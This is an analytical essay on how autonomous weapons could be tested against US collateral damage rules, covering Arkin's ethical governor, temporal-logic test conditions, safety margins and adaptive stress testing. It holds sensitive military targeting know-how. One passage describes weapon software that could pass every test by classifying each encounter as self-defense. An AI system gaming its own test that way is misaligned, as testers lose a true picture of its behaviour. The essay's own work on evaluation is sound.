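The presence of a human analyst does not show whether the estimates were accurate, because an officer can approve every strike in good faith while relying on a number nobody has checked. If Abraham's sources are right, the weak point was the count of people in the house, which an officer could correct only with some other way of knowing who was inside.

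### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known design for a weapon that would judge its own strikes is older than any of these programs. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, called it an "ethical governor", after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described a prototype in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009).

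The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes an attack, the governor converts sensor and mission data into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the authorized zone" or "the target is next to a cultural site". Firing is prohibited by default, and the governor permits it only if it finds grounds to do so.

It next checks the statements against two lists of constraints. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking cultural property, come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. If the attack would violate any of them, the robot is not permitted to fire. Obligations come from the mission's orders and describe what the robot should attack. At least one must apply, so the robot may not fire at something merely because no rule forbids it.

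If the attack passes both checks, the governor estimates the collateral damage. For each combination of available weapon, aiming method and release position, it predicts how likely the attack is to destroy the target and what else it would damage. The governor allows more collateral damage when the target is more militarily necessary. It searches for the combination that best destroys the target with the least harm, and withholds permission if every combination would cause too much collateral damage.

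In an invented example, the limit for a truck is 2 civilian casualties. A large bomb has a 90 percent chance of destroying the truck, with an estimate of 4 casualties. A missile has an 80 percent chance and a smaller missile has a 50 percent chance, both with an estimate of 0. The governor rules out the bomb and chooses the larger missile. If the truck then parks right next to a clinic and all three estimates rise above 2, the governor withholds fire. A human analyst works through weapons, fuzes and aimpoints in much the same way, but can pass a high estimate up to a commander.

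Arkin's team ran the governor in a simulator. In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft found militants gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, as US forces had in Afghanistan in 2006. The rule protecting cultural sites blocked the attack. In another, the aircraft found an enemy convoy in an authorized zone with civilians nearby, and the governor chose a weapon and release position that it predicted would destroy the convoy with acceptable harm.

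These runs showed that the logic could be programmed and produced sensible answers in cases the designers had thought of. They did not test whether a real robot could supply the facts the logic needs, because the simulation already identified the militants, the cemetery and the convoy.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, mainly objected that robots cannot reliably tell a fighter from a civilian, so the rules are applied to unreliable information. This seems right for the cases that have gone worst. The team in Kabul believed that the car carried explosives and that no civilians were near it. Someone who entered those beliefs would have received permission to fire, and the governor's prohibition on attacking civilians would not have prevented it.

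*Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) raised a different objection. It argued that proportionality calls for human judgment about a situation as a whole, and that a programmer can't write down the answer for every situation in advance. The governor needs a number for how much harm each target is worth, and the law doesn't specify one. Commanders also set such numbers in advance when they used cutoff values, but a commander who met an unusual case could depart from the number or call someone senior.

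Arkin claimed only that robots might eventually behave better than soldiers do, not that they would be perfect. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold fire while there is doubt, and it doesn't act out of fear or revenge. This is a serious argument for some kinds of harm, such as shootings by frightened soldiers at checkpoints. It is weaker for air strikes, because drone crews are already thousands of miles from danger, and the mistakes in Kabul came largely from misreading the video.

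An advantage of such rules is that a reviewer can see the reason for each decision. *Collateral Damage Assessment Model for AI System Target Engagement in Military Operations* (Maathuis and Cools, 2025) makes the same point about its own formal damage model. The model covers attacks on an enemy's AI systems, such as command software that shares servers with a hospital, and a human makes the decision. One rule calls for protective measures when the probability of collateral damage is at least 0.75 and its severity is "severe". A reviewer can trace which value triggered the rule and see that severe damage with a probability of 0.74 would not trigger it.

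### Canning's comparison with the cutoff

John Canning, an engineer at the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Dahlgren, is best known for the principle that machines should target machines and leave people to target people. He also proposed that an armed robot compare its own collateral damage estimate with the casualty cutoff value. The robot could proceed if its estimate were at or below the cutoff, but would need a human decision if the estimate were higher.

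This is much simpler than Arkin's governor. Senior people have already set the number, so the robot does not have to work out how much a target is worth, and the comparison is one line of code. It would also have suited a chain of command that used cutoff values to decide which strikes needed higher approval.

The proposal relies on a cutoff value that the Pentagon dropped in 2018. Someone could give the robot a substitute number, but the proposal also uses the cutoff for more than it was meant to do. A commander whose estimate was within the cutoff still had to judge whether the harm was excessive, and could refuse the strike. A robot that fires whenever the estimate is low enough skips this judgment, so under a cutoff of 3 it would carry out a strike expected to kill 3 civilians to hit one parked motorcycle.

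Canning's safeguard also works only when the robot predicts that it will hurt people. An estimate above the cutoff would bring in a human, who might notice that something was wrong. The team in Kabul expected no civilian deaths, and an estimate of zero would not have brought anyone in.

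## Which rules of the procedure can be written as test conditions?

Canning's comparison with the cutoff fits in one line of code, and several other rules in the procedure are almost as short. A tester can write each as a condition that a program checks against a trace. Outsiders have to work from the 2015 edition, so a tester with access to the current rules might write some conditions differently.

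Engineers often write test conditions in temporal logic, a notation for stating what must be true and when. Writing rules from the procedure this way takes only a handful of the notation's symbols.

### Five rules, one at a time

The Joint Chiefs of Staff call positive identification the most important step in Level 1. Forces identify the target while they develop it and again before they engage it. As a test condition, this means that whenever the weapon leaves its launcher, an identification of its target must be in force:

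**□ (release → identified)**

The square means "at every moment of the run". The arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true". *Release* is true only at the instant of launch, so the condition has no effect at any other moment.

The instruction does not say how long an identification lasts. Suppose a weapon's sensor identifies a truck, loses it behind a warehouse for 40 seconds, and then finds a truck of the same color. If *identified* only means that the sensor identified a truck at some point, the strike passes even if this is a different truck. A stricter version is:

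**□ (release → (tracked S identified))**

The S stands for "since". The condition now requires identification followed by unbroken tracking until release, so the strike fails it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same idea to casualty estimates based on observed patterns of life, which lapse when forces lose either the identification or the observations. The stricter version is therefore consistent with the instruction, although a regional command could choose another for its own forces.

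The distance rule needs an extra term. At detonation, the nearest collateral object must be at least the applicable radius away:

**□ ((detonation ∧ low) → distance ≥ radius)**

The symbol ∧ means "and", and *low* means that the strike went ahead on a Low result at Levels 1 to 4. Strikes often reach Level 5 because something is inside the radius, so without *low* the program would fail many Level 5 strikes that were properly approved.

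A Low result also restricts the weapon. At Level 1 it allows almost any conventional weapon in the US inventory, and at Level 2 only guided ones. At Level 3 the result for a guided weapon names a warhead, and the crew may use that one or one with a smaller radius. If the analyst used the radius for a buried explosion, the crew must also set a delayed fuze. The condition is:

**□ (release → (weapon allowed ∧ fuze allowed))**

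A tester can add time restrictions such as "night attack only" in the same way. But the 2015 edition makes attack headings optional for guided weapons in most cases, so a test that required a recommended heading would fail strikes that the instruction permits.

At Level 5, either the casualty estimate is within the limit or the required approval came first:

**□ ((release ∧ level 5) → (estimate ≤ cutoff ∨ ◆ approved))**

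The symbol ∨ means "or", and ◆ means "now or at some earlier moment". A strike with an estimate above the cutoff fails the test if the weapon launches at 14:02:10 and the approval arrives at 14:02:25. *Approved* should refer to the current estimate, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe estimates as perishable. A commander who accepted 4 expected casualties at noon has not accepted the 9 expected in a new estimate at two o'clock. The tester also has to choose a cutoff value to replace the abandoned one.

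The instruction is slightly inconsistent about this comparison. One sentence allows a Low if the estimate is "below" the cutoff, and the next allows it if the estimate is less than or equal to the cutoff. With a cutoff of zero, "below" would make every Level 5 strike High, even one with no expected casualties. The instruction elsewhere defines High as an estimate greater than the cutoff, so the Joint Staff almost certainly meant "less than or equal to."

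Finally, a dual-use target must have had Level 5 analysis before release:

**□ ((release ∧ dual-use) → ◆ level 5 analysis)**

It is hard to decide which targets are dual-use because the general definition covers military targets that also serve a civilian purpose, while a question that the analyst answers at Level 1 also covers any facility that civilians staff or operate. An ammunition plant that supplies only the army but employs civilians is dual-use under the Level 1 question, though perhaps not under the definition. A cautious tester would use the Level 1 question, because more strikes would then go to casualty analysis.

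A full translation would also need conditions for toxic plumes and dams, among others. Some of these would again contain an "or". For instance, if the imagery behind an estimate is more than 90 days old, the analyst must tell the commander about the added risk, so the trace must show either imagery no more than 90 days old or a warning to the commander.

### Distance at the moment of detonation

In the 2015 rule for moving targets, the distance requirement applies only at the moment the weapon detonates. In the first run of the truck example, the truck drove right past the school 14 seconds after launch, while the missile was still in the air. The strike passed because the truck was 90 meters beyond the school when the missile hit. If a tester left out *detonation* and required the truck to stay at least 60 meters from the school throughout the flight, the same strike would fail.

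However, an analyst has to give the result before launch, when nobody knows exactly where the target will be. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for "an appropriate amount of conservatism" about the weapon's time of flight, the delay between clearance and launch, and the target's speed and maneuvers. The analyst may call the strike Low only with "reasonable confidence" that the target will be far enough away at detonation.

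A tester therefore needs one condition for the distance at detonation and another for the forecast at release. Checking the distance takes one subtraction, but the forecast is harder to check because the instruction gives no percentage for "reasonable confidence". If the tester chose 95 percent, a program could rerun the simulation from the moment of launch 200 times, vary how the driver behaves, and require at least 190 runs to end outside the radius. A weapon could make a sound forecast and still break the distance rule in one run because the driver swerved, or make a reckless forecast and meet the distance rule by luck.

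The instruction also lets the analyst draw the radius around the collateral objects along the target's likely route, instead of around the target. A strike inside any of these areas would be High. In the truck example, the area around the school covers 120 meters of road. At a steady 15 meters per second, the truck travels 300 meters during the missile's 20-second flight. A missile launched when the truck is between 240 and 360 meters short of the school would therefore hit the truck inside the area. An autonomous weapon could store the 8 seconds the truck takes to cross that stretch as a no-launch window.

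The window is reliable only if the truck keeps its speed. In the run where the truck slowed for a bend, the missile launched when the truck was 210 meters short of the school, which is outside the window. It still hit the truck 40 meters from the school.

A guided weapon normally qualifies for the shorter buried-explosion radius only if its warhead detonates underground or inside a substantial structure, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff say that a moving target does not count as a substantial structure. The software should therefore fail the test if it applies the shorter radius because a simulated missile exploded inside a moving truck.

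### Fifteen meters to spare

The distance condition also gives a margin, which measures how far the trace is from violating the requirement. The trace passes if the margin is zero or more. Suppose a house is 55 meters from the target truck and the radius is 40 meters. The margin is 55 − 40, or +15 meters. If the truck has moved 20 meters closer to the house by the time the missile hits, the margin is −5 meters and the strike breaks the rule.

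Measuring the margin by which a strike passes separates runs that a pass/fail result would treat as equal. A strike that passed by 2 meters deserves a closer look than one that passed by 200, and a search program can use the difference to look for failures.

Collateral objects may have different radii, because the Level 4 radius depends on how well a building withstands blast. For example, a solid house 45 meters away with a radius of 35 meters gives a margin of +10 meters, while a flimsy house 50 meters away with a radius of 55 meters gives a margin of −5 meters. The margin for the strike should be the lowest, −5 meters, even though the solid house is nearer. Analysts generally work from the nearest object, which is fine when the buildings are alike. A program can check every building with almost no extra computation.

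Canals that run above the surrounding ground are an exception to the subtraction. For weapons of the 500-pound class and larger, the Joint Chiefs of Staff let the analyst use half the Level 4 radius. If the radius is 40 meters and the canal is 30 meters away, the ordinary subtraction gives a margin of −10 meters. But the canal is outside the 20-meter half radius, so the result can be Low, and the correct margin is +10 meters. For smaller weapons, such a canal does not prevent a Low at Level 4. The simulator therefore has to record each object's type as well as its location.

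A tester also has to choose the point to measure from. Before a strike, the analyst measures from the aimpoint or the target's outline. In a simulation, the tester also knows exactly where the bomb exploded, but measuring from there would count the miss twice, because the tabulated radius already allows for error.

In the earlier example, the tabulated radius was 40 meters, which included an effects distance of 28 meters, 10 meters for error and 2 for rounding up. If the aimpoint is 42 meters from a bus stop and the bomb lands 6 meters closer to it, the margin is +2 meters measured from the aimpoint but −4 meters measured from the explosion. The second margin is negative even though the bus stop is 36 meters from the explosion, where the risk is below the 10 percent threshold. A tester who measures from the explosion should subtract only the effects distance, which gives +8 meters. The tables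 do not list that distance separately, so the tester would need the data behind them.

The reliability of small margins also depends on the accuracy of the map. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some imagery with a resolution of 5 or 10 meters are too inaccurate for automated tools to plot no-strike locations reliably. A weapon that relied on such coordinates could calculate a margin of +2 meters when the true margin was negative.

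### Rules that give only a yes or no

Most of the other conditions have no useful margin.

| Rule | What the trace must record | Kind of result |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Time of identification, any break in tracking | Yes or no |
| Distance | Position of the target and each collateral object at detonation, type of object, radius | Meters |
| Weapon and fuze | Restrictions attached to the Low, weapon and fuze used | Yes or no |
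| Casualty limit | Estimate, limit, time and scope of any approval | People, in jumps; approval is yes or no |
| Dual-use target | Status of the target, time of Level 5 analysis | Yes or no |

A tester could invent numerical margins for some of these rules, such as the time between an approval's arrival and launch. But an approval that arrived 40 seconds before launch is no more valid than one that arrived 5 seconds before.

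The procedure requires "reasonable certainty" in identifying a target but doesn't define it as a score. A tester could set a minimum score, because recognition software often produces a confidence score. If the tester requires at least 0.95 and the weapon reports 0.97, the margin is +0.02. But the score comes from the software being tested, which may be wrong. A weapon that misidentified an ambulance with a score of 0.99 would have a better margin than one that correctly identified a tank with 0.96.

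The casualty estimate is a number, but it can jump when the aimpoint moves slightly. In the earlier example of the house, moving the aimpoint by one foot raises the estimate from 1 to 4. With a cutoff of 3, the margin drops directly from +2 to −1. A tester who saw only the run with +2 could not tell that the strike was one foot from failing.

Rounding the total up is one source of jumps in the margin, and the tester can remove it by calculating the margin from the unrounded total. The Low and High results stay the same, because rounding up never changes whether a total exceeds a whole-number cutoff. If the cutoff is 3, for example, a total of 2.9 is within it before and after being rounded to 3, and a total of 3.1 exceeds it before and after being rounded to 4.

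Rounding the affected share of a building to a multiple of 5 percent can change the result. For example, suppose a house has 2,400 square feet, 2.5 people per 1,000 square feet and a casualty factor of 1.0. If 52 percent of it is inside the hazard area, the analyst records 50 percent and the estimate is 3. Without that rounding, the estimate would be 3.12, which rounds up to 4 and exceeds the cutoff. A tester applying the procedure as written therefore has to keep this step.

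The test also has to keep the two casualty factors, 0.25 and 1.0. Instead of changing them, the tester can report a second margin, the distance between the nearest wall and the inner half of the radius, where the higher factor begins. In the example with an estimate of 1, that distance is half a foot, which is a clear warning.

Margins in different units are also hard to combine. A run with a distance margin of +15 meters and a casualty margin of −1 has broken a rule, and adding the two margins would hide that. If one run passes by 2 meters and another by 1 casualty, neither is obviously closer to failure. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units, but this is impossible when the limit is zero. Reporting the margins separately is probably better.

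### The weapon's estimate and the true positions

In a simulation, a tester can check the same condition against the weapon's estimate of where a house is and how many people are in it, or against the true values, which the tester knows because the simulator placed the house and the people. The two checks can give different answers.

Suppose the radius is 40 meters and one house matters. The estimate and the truth can combine in four ways:

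| Weapon's estimate | True distance | Estimated result | True result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 m | 55 m | Low | Low |
| 55 m | 30 m | Low | High |
| 30 m | 55 m | High | Low |
| 30 m | 30 m | High | High |

If both results are Low, the strike meets the distance condition on either version of the facts, but the weapon may have passed by luck. A weapon whose broken camera never detects houses would score perfectly in an empty desert, so the test needs scenarios with people in them.

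The most dangerous combination is a Low estimate when a house is only 30 meters away. The people in the house are inside the radius, and the weapon's decision logic works as designed, but the sensors, the map or the software that interprets them is at fault. People made the same kind of error in the Kabul strike. A tester who checked only the weapon's own estimate would pass the run.

A weapon may return a High estimate when the house is really 55 meters away, perhaps because it classified a haystack as a house. If it then holds fire, it loses a strike that would have met the distance condition, which harms the mission but not civilians. If it fires without approval, it has fired despite its own estimate, and nobody was in the radius only because that estimate was wrong. A tester who counted only harm would miss this fault, and the same weapon could kill someone in the next run.

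When both results are High, the weapon has measured correctly and should hold fire or ask for approval. If it fires without approval, the fault is in the decision logic. A fault there is probably easier to find and fix than one in perception.

Testers should check for violations against both the weapon's estimate and the true facts, but they may not want to blame the weapon for every violation on the true facts. The law may excuse a commander who carefully estimated collateral damage as Low and was wrong. Extending that excuse to any estimate a weapon makes would be a mistake, because a weapon that never looked for civilians would always be excused.

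Testers could deal with this by adding a third estimate, in which a competent analyst uses the same sensor data and databases as the weapon to decide whether the strike was Low. If the analyst finds the family and the weapon did not, the weapon is at fault. If no analyst could have found them, the problem lies with the mission plan or the procedure. The third estimate would be expensive, so testers would probably make it only for runs in which the weapon estimated Low and the true result was High.

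The true result is also different from the number of people hurt. The radius limits the risk of injury but does not remove it, so if a tester counted every simulated injury as a violation, a weapon that followed the procedure perfectly would sometimes fail. Simulated casualties are worth recording separately.

### Does a violation make a strike wrongful?

The most serious objection to using the procedure as a test is that it was never meant to separate lawful strikes from unlawful ones. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require regional commanders to apply the method when they evaluate proportionality, but the estimate does not bind the commanders. The procedure also allows for limits beyond what the law requires, which the US government imposes for policy reasons such as the sensitivities of a partner country.

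A weapon can therefore break one of the conditions without doing anything wrong. Suppose a missile hits an enemy truck in the desert, 20 meters from a civilian power line and far from any people. If the weapon fired after mistakenly rating the strike Level 4 Low, and the radius is 40 meters, the strike breaks the distance condition. A correct analysis would have rated it Level 5 Low, with no expected casualties.

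The objection is weaker for strikes that a senior commander has approved. The casualty condition contains "or approved", so a strike with a High result passes if it was approved beforehand. The trace only has to show that the approver had the authority to approve it.

Self-defense, which the procedure does not restrict, is harder to write as a test condition. The instruction requires only that the force not exceed what is needed for a decisive response. A tester could add "or self-defense" to the conditions, but someone would then have to decide whether there was a hostile act or a demonstrated intent to commit one. If the weapon's software decides, a weapon that classifies every encounter as self-defense will pass every run. The scenario's designer should therefore decide this before the run starts.

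Hasty strikes need only a partial exemption. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say the method is not intended to stop a commander from responding to targets of opportunity, but they do not say the commander may skip the estimate. They provide the quick field estimate for such cases, which uses the same tables but typically stops before Level 4. A tester could likewise apply the Level 3 radius when time is short. Lack of time is also a weaker excuse for software than for an aircrew, because a computer can do the subtraction almost instantly, though finding out who is nearby may still take time.

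Conversely, a weapon can meet all the conditions and still break the law. Suppose the cutoff is 5 casualties and the target is a fuel truck. A large bomb has an estimate of 3, and a small missile that is just as likely to destroy the truck has an estimate of 0. The bomb is under the cutoff, so the strike passes, but choosing it over the missile would probably violate the rule of precautions. The procedure directs analysts to look for a less harmful option, and a tester could add the condition that no available weapon with the same chance of success had a lower estimate.

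Under the Geneva Conventions, a hospital that the enemy uses for military purposes loses its protection only after the enemy has failed to heed a warning, which must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate. A weapon could correctly recognize the military use, follow every distance and casualty rule, and still attack without warning. A test can easily check the trace for a warning, but it takes judgment to decide whether the time limit was reasonable or whether 3 deaths would be excessive for one truck.

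A test standard may be stricter than the law, which is a good reply to the first half of the objection. A driving examiner can fail a learner for a legal maneuver, and the Pentagon could likewise refuse to buy a weapon that fires on a High result without human approval, even though a commander might lawfully have approved the strike. A weapon that passes this test will hold fire in some cases where firing would have been lawful, but a person can still approve those strikes if there is time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also say that nobody should read the method as state practice, one of the things that can create customary international law. Using it in a test would therefore be weak evidence that the United States regards every rule in it as law.

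The reply works less well for weapons that protect troops. If a weapon has to wait for approval while soldiers are under fire, the delay may get them killed, so a tester should judge those scenarios separately. The reply also doesn't answer the second half of the objection. In the fuel truck and hospital cases, the conditions are looser than the law, and applying them more strictly would not help. The tester has to add new conditions where a program can check them and leave the rest to people.

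### What US policy requires of a test

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is meant to reduce the chance and the consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive's original 2012 definition of this term, quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, covers damage to people or objects that the operators did not intend to target, including "unacceptable levels of collateral damage" beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. That definition makes too much collateral damage a kind of failure, but gives no distance or number of casualties.

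The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) reproduces the 2023 directive's test requirements. Developers must check that the hardware and software meet their specification (verification) and suit their purpose (validation). The system must then undergo realistic tests, including an analysis of unexpected behavior that emerges when its parts work together. If the system uses AI, testers must confirm that it is robust "according to design requirements". After later changes, they must show that critical safety features have not become worse, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible.

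Senior officials review the weapon twice, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

None of these test requirements mentions the collateral damage procedure. Under the phrase "according to design requirements," whoever writes those requirements decides much of what gets tested. Unless they include a minimum distance from civilians, a weapon could pass that test without anyone measuring the distance.

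The guidebook is advisory, not a directive. Its policy chapter covers seven policies but leaves out the collateral damage instruction. This may be partly because the guidebook comes from the Pentagon's research and engineering staff and the instruction from the Joint Staff's targeting division.

According to the Department of Defense guidebook, requirements for autonomous systems are often "incomplete, inconsistent, subjective, untestable, or poorly defined". The procedure could help with this, since the distance condition is at least testable: it specifies a moment, two positions and a number. The guidebook also covers formal verification, adversarial testing and the automated search for boundaries where a system's behavior changes, all of which need a clear definition of failure.

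One of the seven policies, Instruction 5000.61, requires the department to validate its simulations and accredit them for a specific use. For a test of collateral damage, validation should include checking where the simulator puts people, because a simulator that leaves every courtyard empty can't give useful casualty estimates, even if it models the missile's flight perfectly.

These policies may already be changing. The January 2023 edition of the directive was still the latest in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Secretary of War to update it within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't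 Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending on July 24, and it is unclear whether the department has issued it since.

The Pentagon has also revised its targeting doctrine. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes the revision, which the Pentagon approved in April 2026 and has not published. The revision says that the speed of future warfare may require US forces "to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always involved in critical decisions.

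A week after the White House order, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Pentagon with concerns about a rapid update to the directive. He asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version compressed testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment over the use of force. Less time for testing would make conditions that a program can check more attractive, because a computer can apply them to thousands of traces overnight. People would still need time to decide whether the simulated families are in realistic places.

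## What could a simulated search for violations find, and what would a pass show?

A computer can check traces from thousands of simulated runs overnight, but if violations are rare, randomly chosen runs may never include one. Adaptive stress testing instead steers the simulation toward the most likely failure by controlling variables such as sensor noise, launch delays and where civilians walk.

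### How the search works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for testing any system that a simulator can run step by step. At each step, a search program picks the disturbances, and the simulator returns their probability, whether a failure has occurred, and how far the run is from failure (the miss distance). The program scores the run by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities, then adding a large bonus if the run ended in failure or subtracting the miss distance if it did not. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so if the bonus is large enough, the most probable run that ends in failure gets the highest score.

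Probability matters because almost any system fails if conditions are bad enough. Lee and colleagues give the example of an oncoming car that swerves into our lane at the last moment, which no driver could avoid. Similarly, a simulated family could run up to the target half a second before the missile hits. A tester would learn little from that test, because no weapon could have passed it. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) also favors realistic scenarios, on the grounds that failures in familiar conditions are more likely to recur after deployment.

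The program first tries disturbances more or less at random and builds a tree of its choices. It returns more often to branches that scored well, but it also gives a scoring bonus to branches it has rarely tried, so that it doesn't keep repeating the first promising one.

The tester does not need to inspect the weapon's software. The program can choose the seeds, the numbers that determine the output of the simulator's random number generator, instead of setting each disturbance directly. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends this for an aircraft simulator that was too complicated to control in detail. Replaying the same seeds reproduces the failure exactly, which is useful if the manufacturer won't release its code.

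### Near collisions in simulated airspace

Lee and colleagues used the method to help validate ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They searched for near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

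The team searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 runs for each, and found a near collision in 18 of them. With three aircraft, they found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. Plain random sampling of two-aircraft encounters, given the same computing time as the search, found no near collisions.

The informative failures included several three-aircraft encounters in which the systems sent each other conflicting messages about who should climb, and then gave all three pilots the same climb rate to follow. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it. Other failures depended on unlikely behavior, such as a pilot who maneuvered against the instruction before obeying it.

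The 18 percent is the share of encounters in which the search found at least one near collision in 2,000 runs, so it is not a failure rate. Lee and colleagues also cite a study of a later prototype, which simulated almost 6 million encounters and estimated the probability of a near collision at about 1.7 in 10,000.

A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for cases where only one fails. Of the 27,000 runs the search returned, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search found 39 that did so only with TCAS. This could help check compliance with the Pentagon's requirement that changes to an autonomous weapon not make its critical safety features worse. A tester could search for strikes in which the updated weapon breaks the distance rule and the old version does not.

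### A vehicle 150 meters from a house

Suppose a missile has a collateral effects radius of 120 meters, and its target is a vehicle on a road that stays 150 meters from a house. The weapon's software subtracts the radius from the distance to the house, gets a margin of +30 meters and clears the strike. The missile normally launches at once and follows the moving vehicle, arriving after 3 seconds.

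The simulator randomly varies the driver's behavior and the missile's launch time, using invented probabilities. In 1 run out of 10, the driver turns toward the house at the moment of clearance. The driver then approaches at 10 meters per second, except in 1 out of 100 of these runs, when the speed is 20 meters per second. Separately, in 1 run out of 10 the missile launches 2 seconds late.

The table shows four of the possible runs. The score includes a bonus of 100 for a violation and uses the margin as the miss distance.

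| What happens | Distance at detonation | Margin | Chance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver stays on the road, launch on time | 150 m | +30 m | 81% | −30.2 |
| Driver turns, launch on time | 120 m | 0 m | 8.9% | −2.4 |
| Driver turns, launch late | 100 m | −20 m | 0.99% | +95.4 |
| Driver turns and races, launch on time | 90 m | −30 m | 0.09% | +93.0 |

The search will probably start with runs like the first. When it tries the turn, the margin falls to zero. This run still passes, because the rule allows a target exactly at the radius, but it scores much higher, so the program simulates more drivers who turn. If it then tries a late launch, the missile detonates 5 seconds after clearance, when the vehicle has traveled 50 meters and is 100 meters from the house. The margin is then −20 meters.

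The program may also find the case of the racing driver, which breaks the rule by a wider margin, but it still returns the late launch because that is 11 times as likely. A search for the largest violation would have returned the racing driver instead.

An engineer who replays the late launch can see that the software relied on the distance at clearance, although the rule concerns the distance at detonation. To fix this, the software has to measure the distance again just before launch and allow for the flight, during which the vehicle can cover another 30 meters. It should therefore launch only if the vehicle is at least 150 meters from the house at that moment. Measuring again would not be enough on its own, because the vehicle is 130 meters from the house after the 2-second delay and the margin is still +10 meters.

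With this fix, the weapon holds fire in the late-launch run, and a new search would find the run with the racing driver. To prevent that failure too, the software would have to require 180 meters. It would then refuse this strike, although launching on time would break the rule in only about 1 run in 1,000. The first fix lowers the simulated failure rate from about 1.1 percent to 0.09 percent. The engineer can't tell from the search whether that is low enough, and the instruction requires only "reasonable confidence".

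Random runs would also have found the problem in this small example, since about 1 in 92 breaks the rule. But a realistic simulator with 10 possible disturbances each second for 20 seconds has 10^20 possible runs, and only a tiny share of them may end in a violation.

### Rules without a distance

The distance rule suits this kind of search because its margin measures how close a run came to a violation, which helps the program find one. Most of the other conditions give only a yes or no. Lee and colleagues allow for this by subtracting the same large penalty from the score of every run that doesn't fail, but they note that a good miss distance, a measure of how close a run came to failing, can greatly speed up the search. Without one, a run in which the weapon almost misclassified an ambulance as a truck scores no better than one in which it never came close to that error.

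Misidentified targets seem to be the leading cause of harm in carefully planned strikes. A tester could use the weapon's own confidence scores to guide the search for these errors. If the software rates an ambulance as 70 percent likely to be an ambulance and 25 percent likely to be a military truck, the search program can look for dust, glare or camera angles that narrow the gap. Using the scores to guide the search is safer than using them to decide whether the weapon passes, because the vehicle's true identity is recorded in the simulation and the tester can judge the run without them.

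### The method in 2026

Recent versions of the search use neural networks. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, used such a search to test a simulated ship equipped with collision-avoidance software. The search program steered two other ships, each of which could change course up to five times. After training on 100 traffic situations, it caused a collision in 68 of them.

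None of the three learning algorithms compared found every failure. In one situation, the ship under test was much faster than the other two ships, and only the algorithm with the lowest average score found a collision. It did so by steering a ship through a sharp turn. A tester who used only the algorithm with the highest average score would have recorded a pass for that situation.

The researchers then changed the collision-avoidance software so that the ship turned left instead of right. Without further training, the same search program caused collisions in only 19 of the 100 situations. After they trained it on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 percent. Much of the fall from 68 to 19 therefore came from an outdated search, but it could be mistaken for a large improvement in the ship's safety. A weapon tester would have to retrain the search after each software update to avoid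 this error. In this study, training generally took more than five days on 64 processor cores.

Other researchers are trying to reduce the computation a search needs. *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing* (2021) reports a faster way to search detailed simulators. *DreamTest* (2026) uses a learned model that takes less computation than the simulator, so that testers can use the simulator only for the runs most likely to fail. It also counts the distinct kinds of failure the search finds, which is sensible because a hundred runs in which the driver turns toward the same house may all come from one fault.

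No simulated search for violations by an armed autonomous system appears to be public. The closest work is a proposal in *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the German research institute fortiss. Fortiss has used its open-source tool OpenSBT, with the car-parts maker DENSO, to search for failures in automatic emergency braking. *Software-Defined Defence* says the same search could look for failures in drone navigation or target identification caused by jamming or false signals. It describes tests under jamming, spoofing and sensor denial as next steps.

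They are probably right that the search would transfer, since it needs only a simulator and a score, but the institute has an interest in this claim because it is offering itself as a partner for such work. The lack of published results is weak evidence that armed forces have not run such searches, because a list of the conditions under which a weapon fails would be valuable to an enemy and they would have reason to keep it secret.

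### What 300 clean runs show

Random runs are a poor way to find rare violations, but they can show how rare the violations are. If a tester draws 300 independent runs at random and none breaks a rule, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. The same arithmetic applies to investigating real strikes.

If no run produces a violation, this upper bound is about 3 divided by the number of runs. To support a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 runs without a violation. If one run fails, the total needed rises to about 47,000. At one minute per run, 30,000 runs take about 500 hours on a single processor core, or 8 hours on 64 cores.

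Only runs in which the weapon launches test the distance rule, so those are the runs to count. Suppose the weapon held fire in 280 of the 300 runs and launched in the other 20 without a violation. The upper bound on its failure rate per launch would be about 14 percent. A very cautious weapon could therefore have an excellent record across all runs but provide only weak evidence that it follows the distance rule when it launches.

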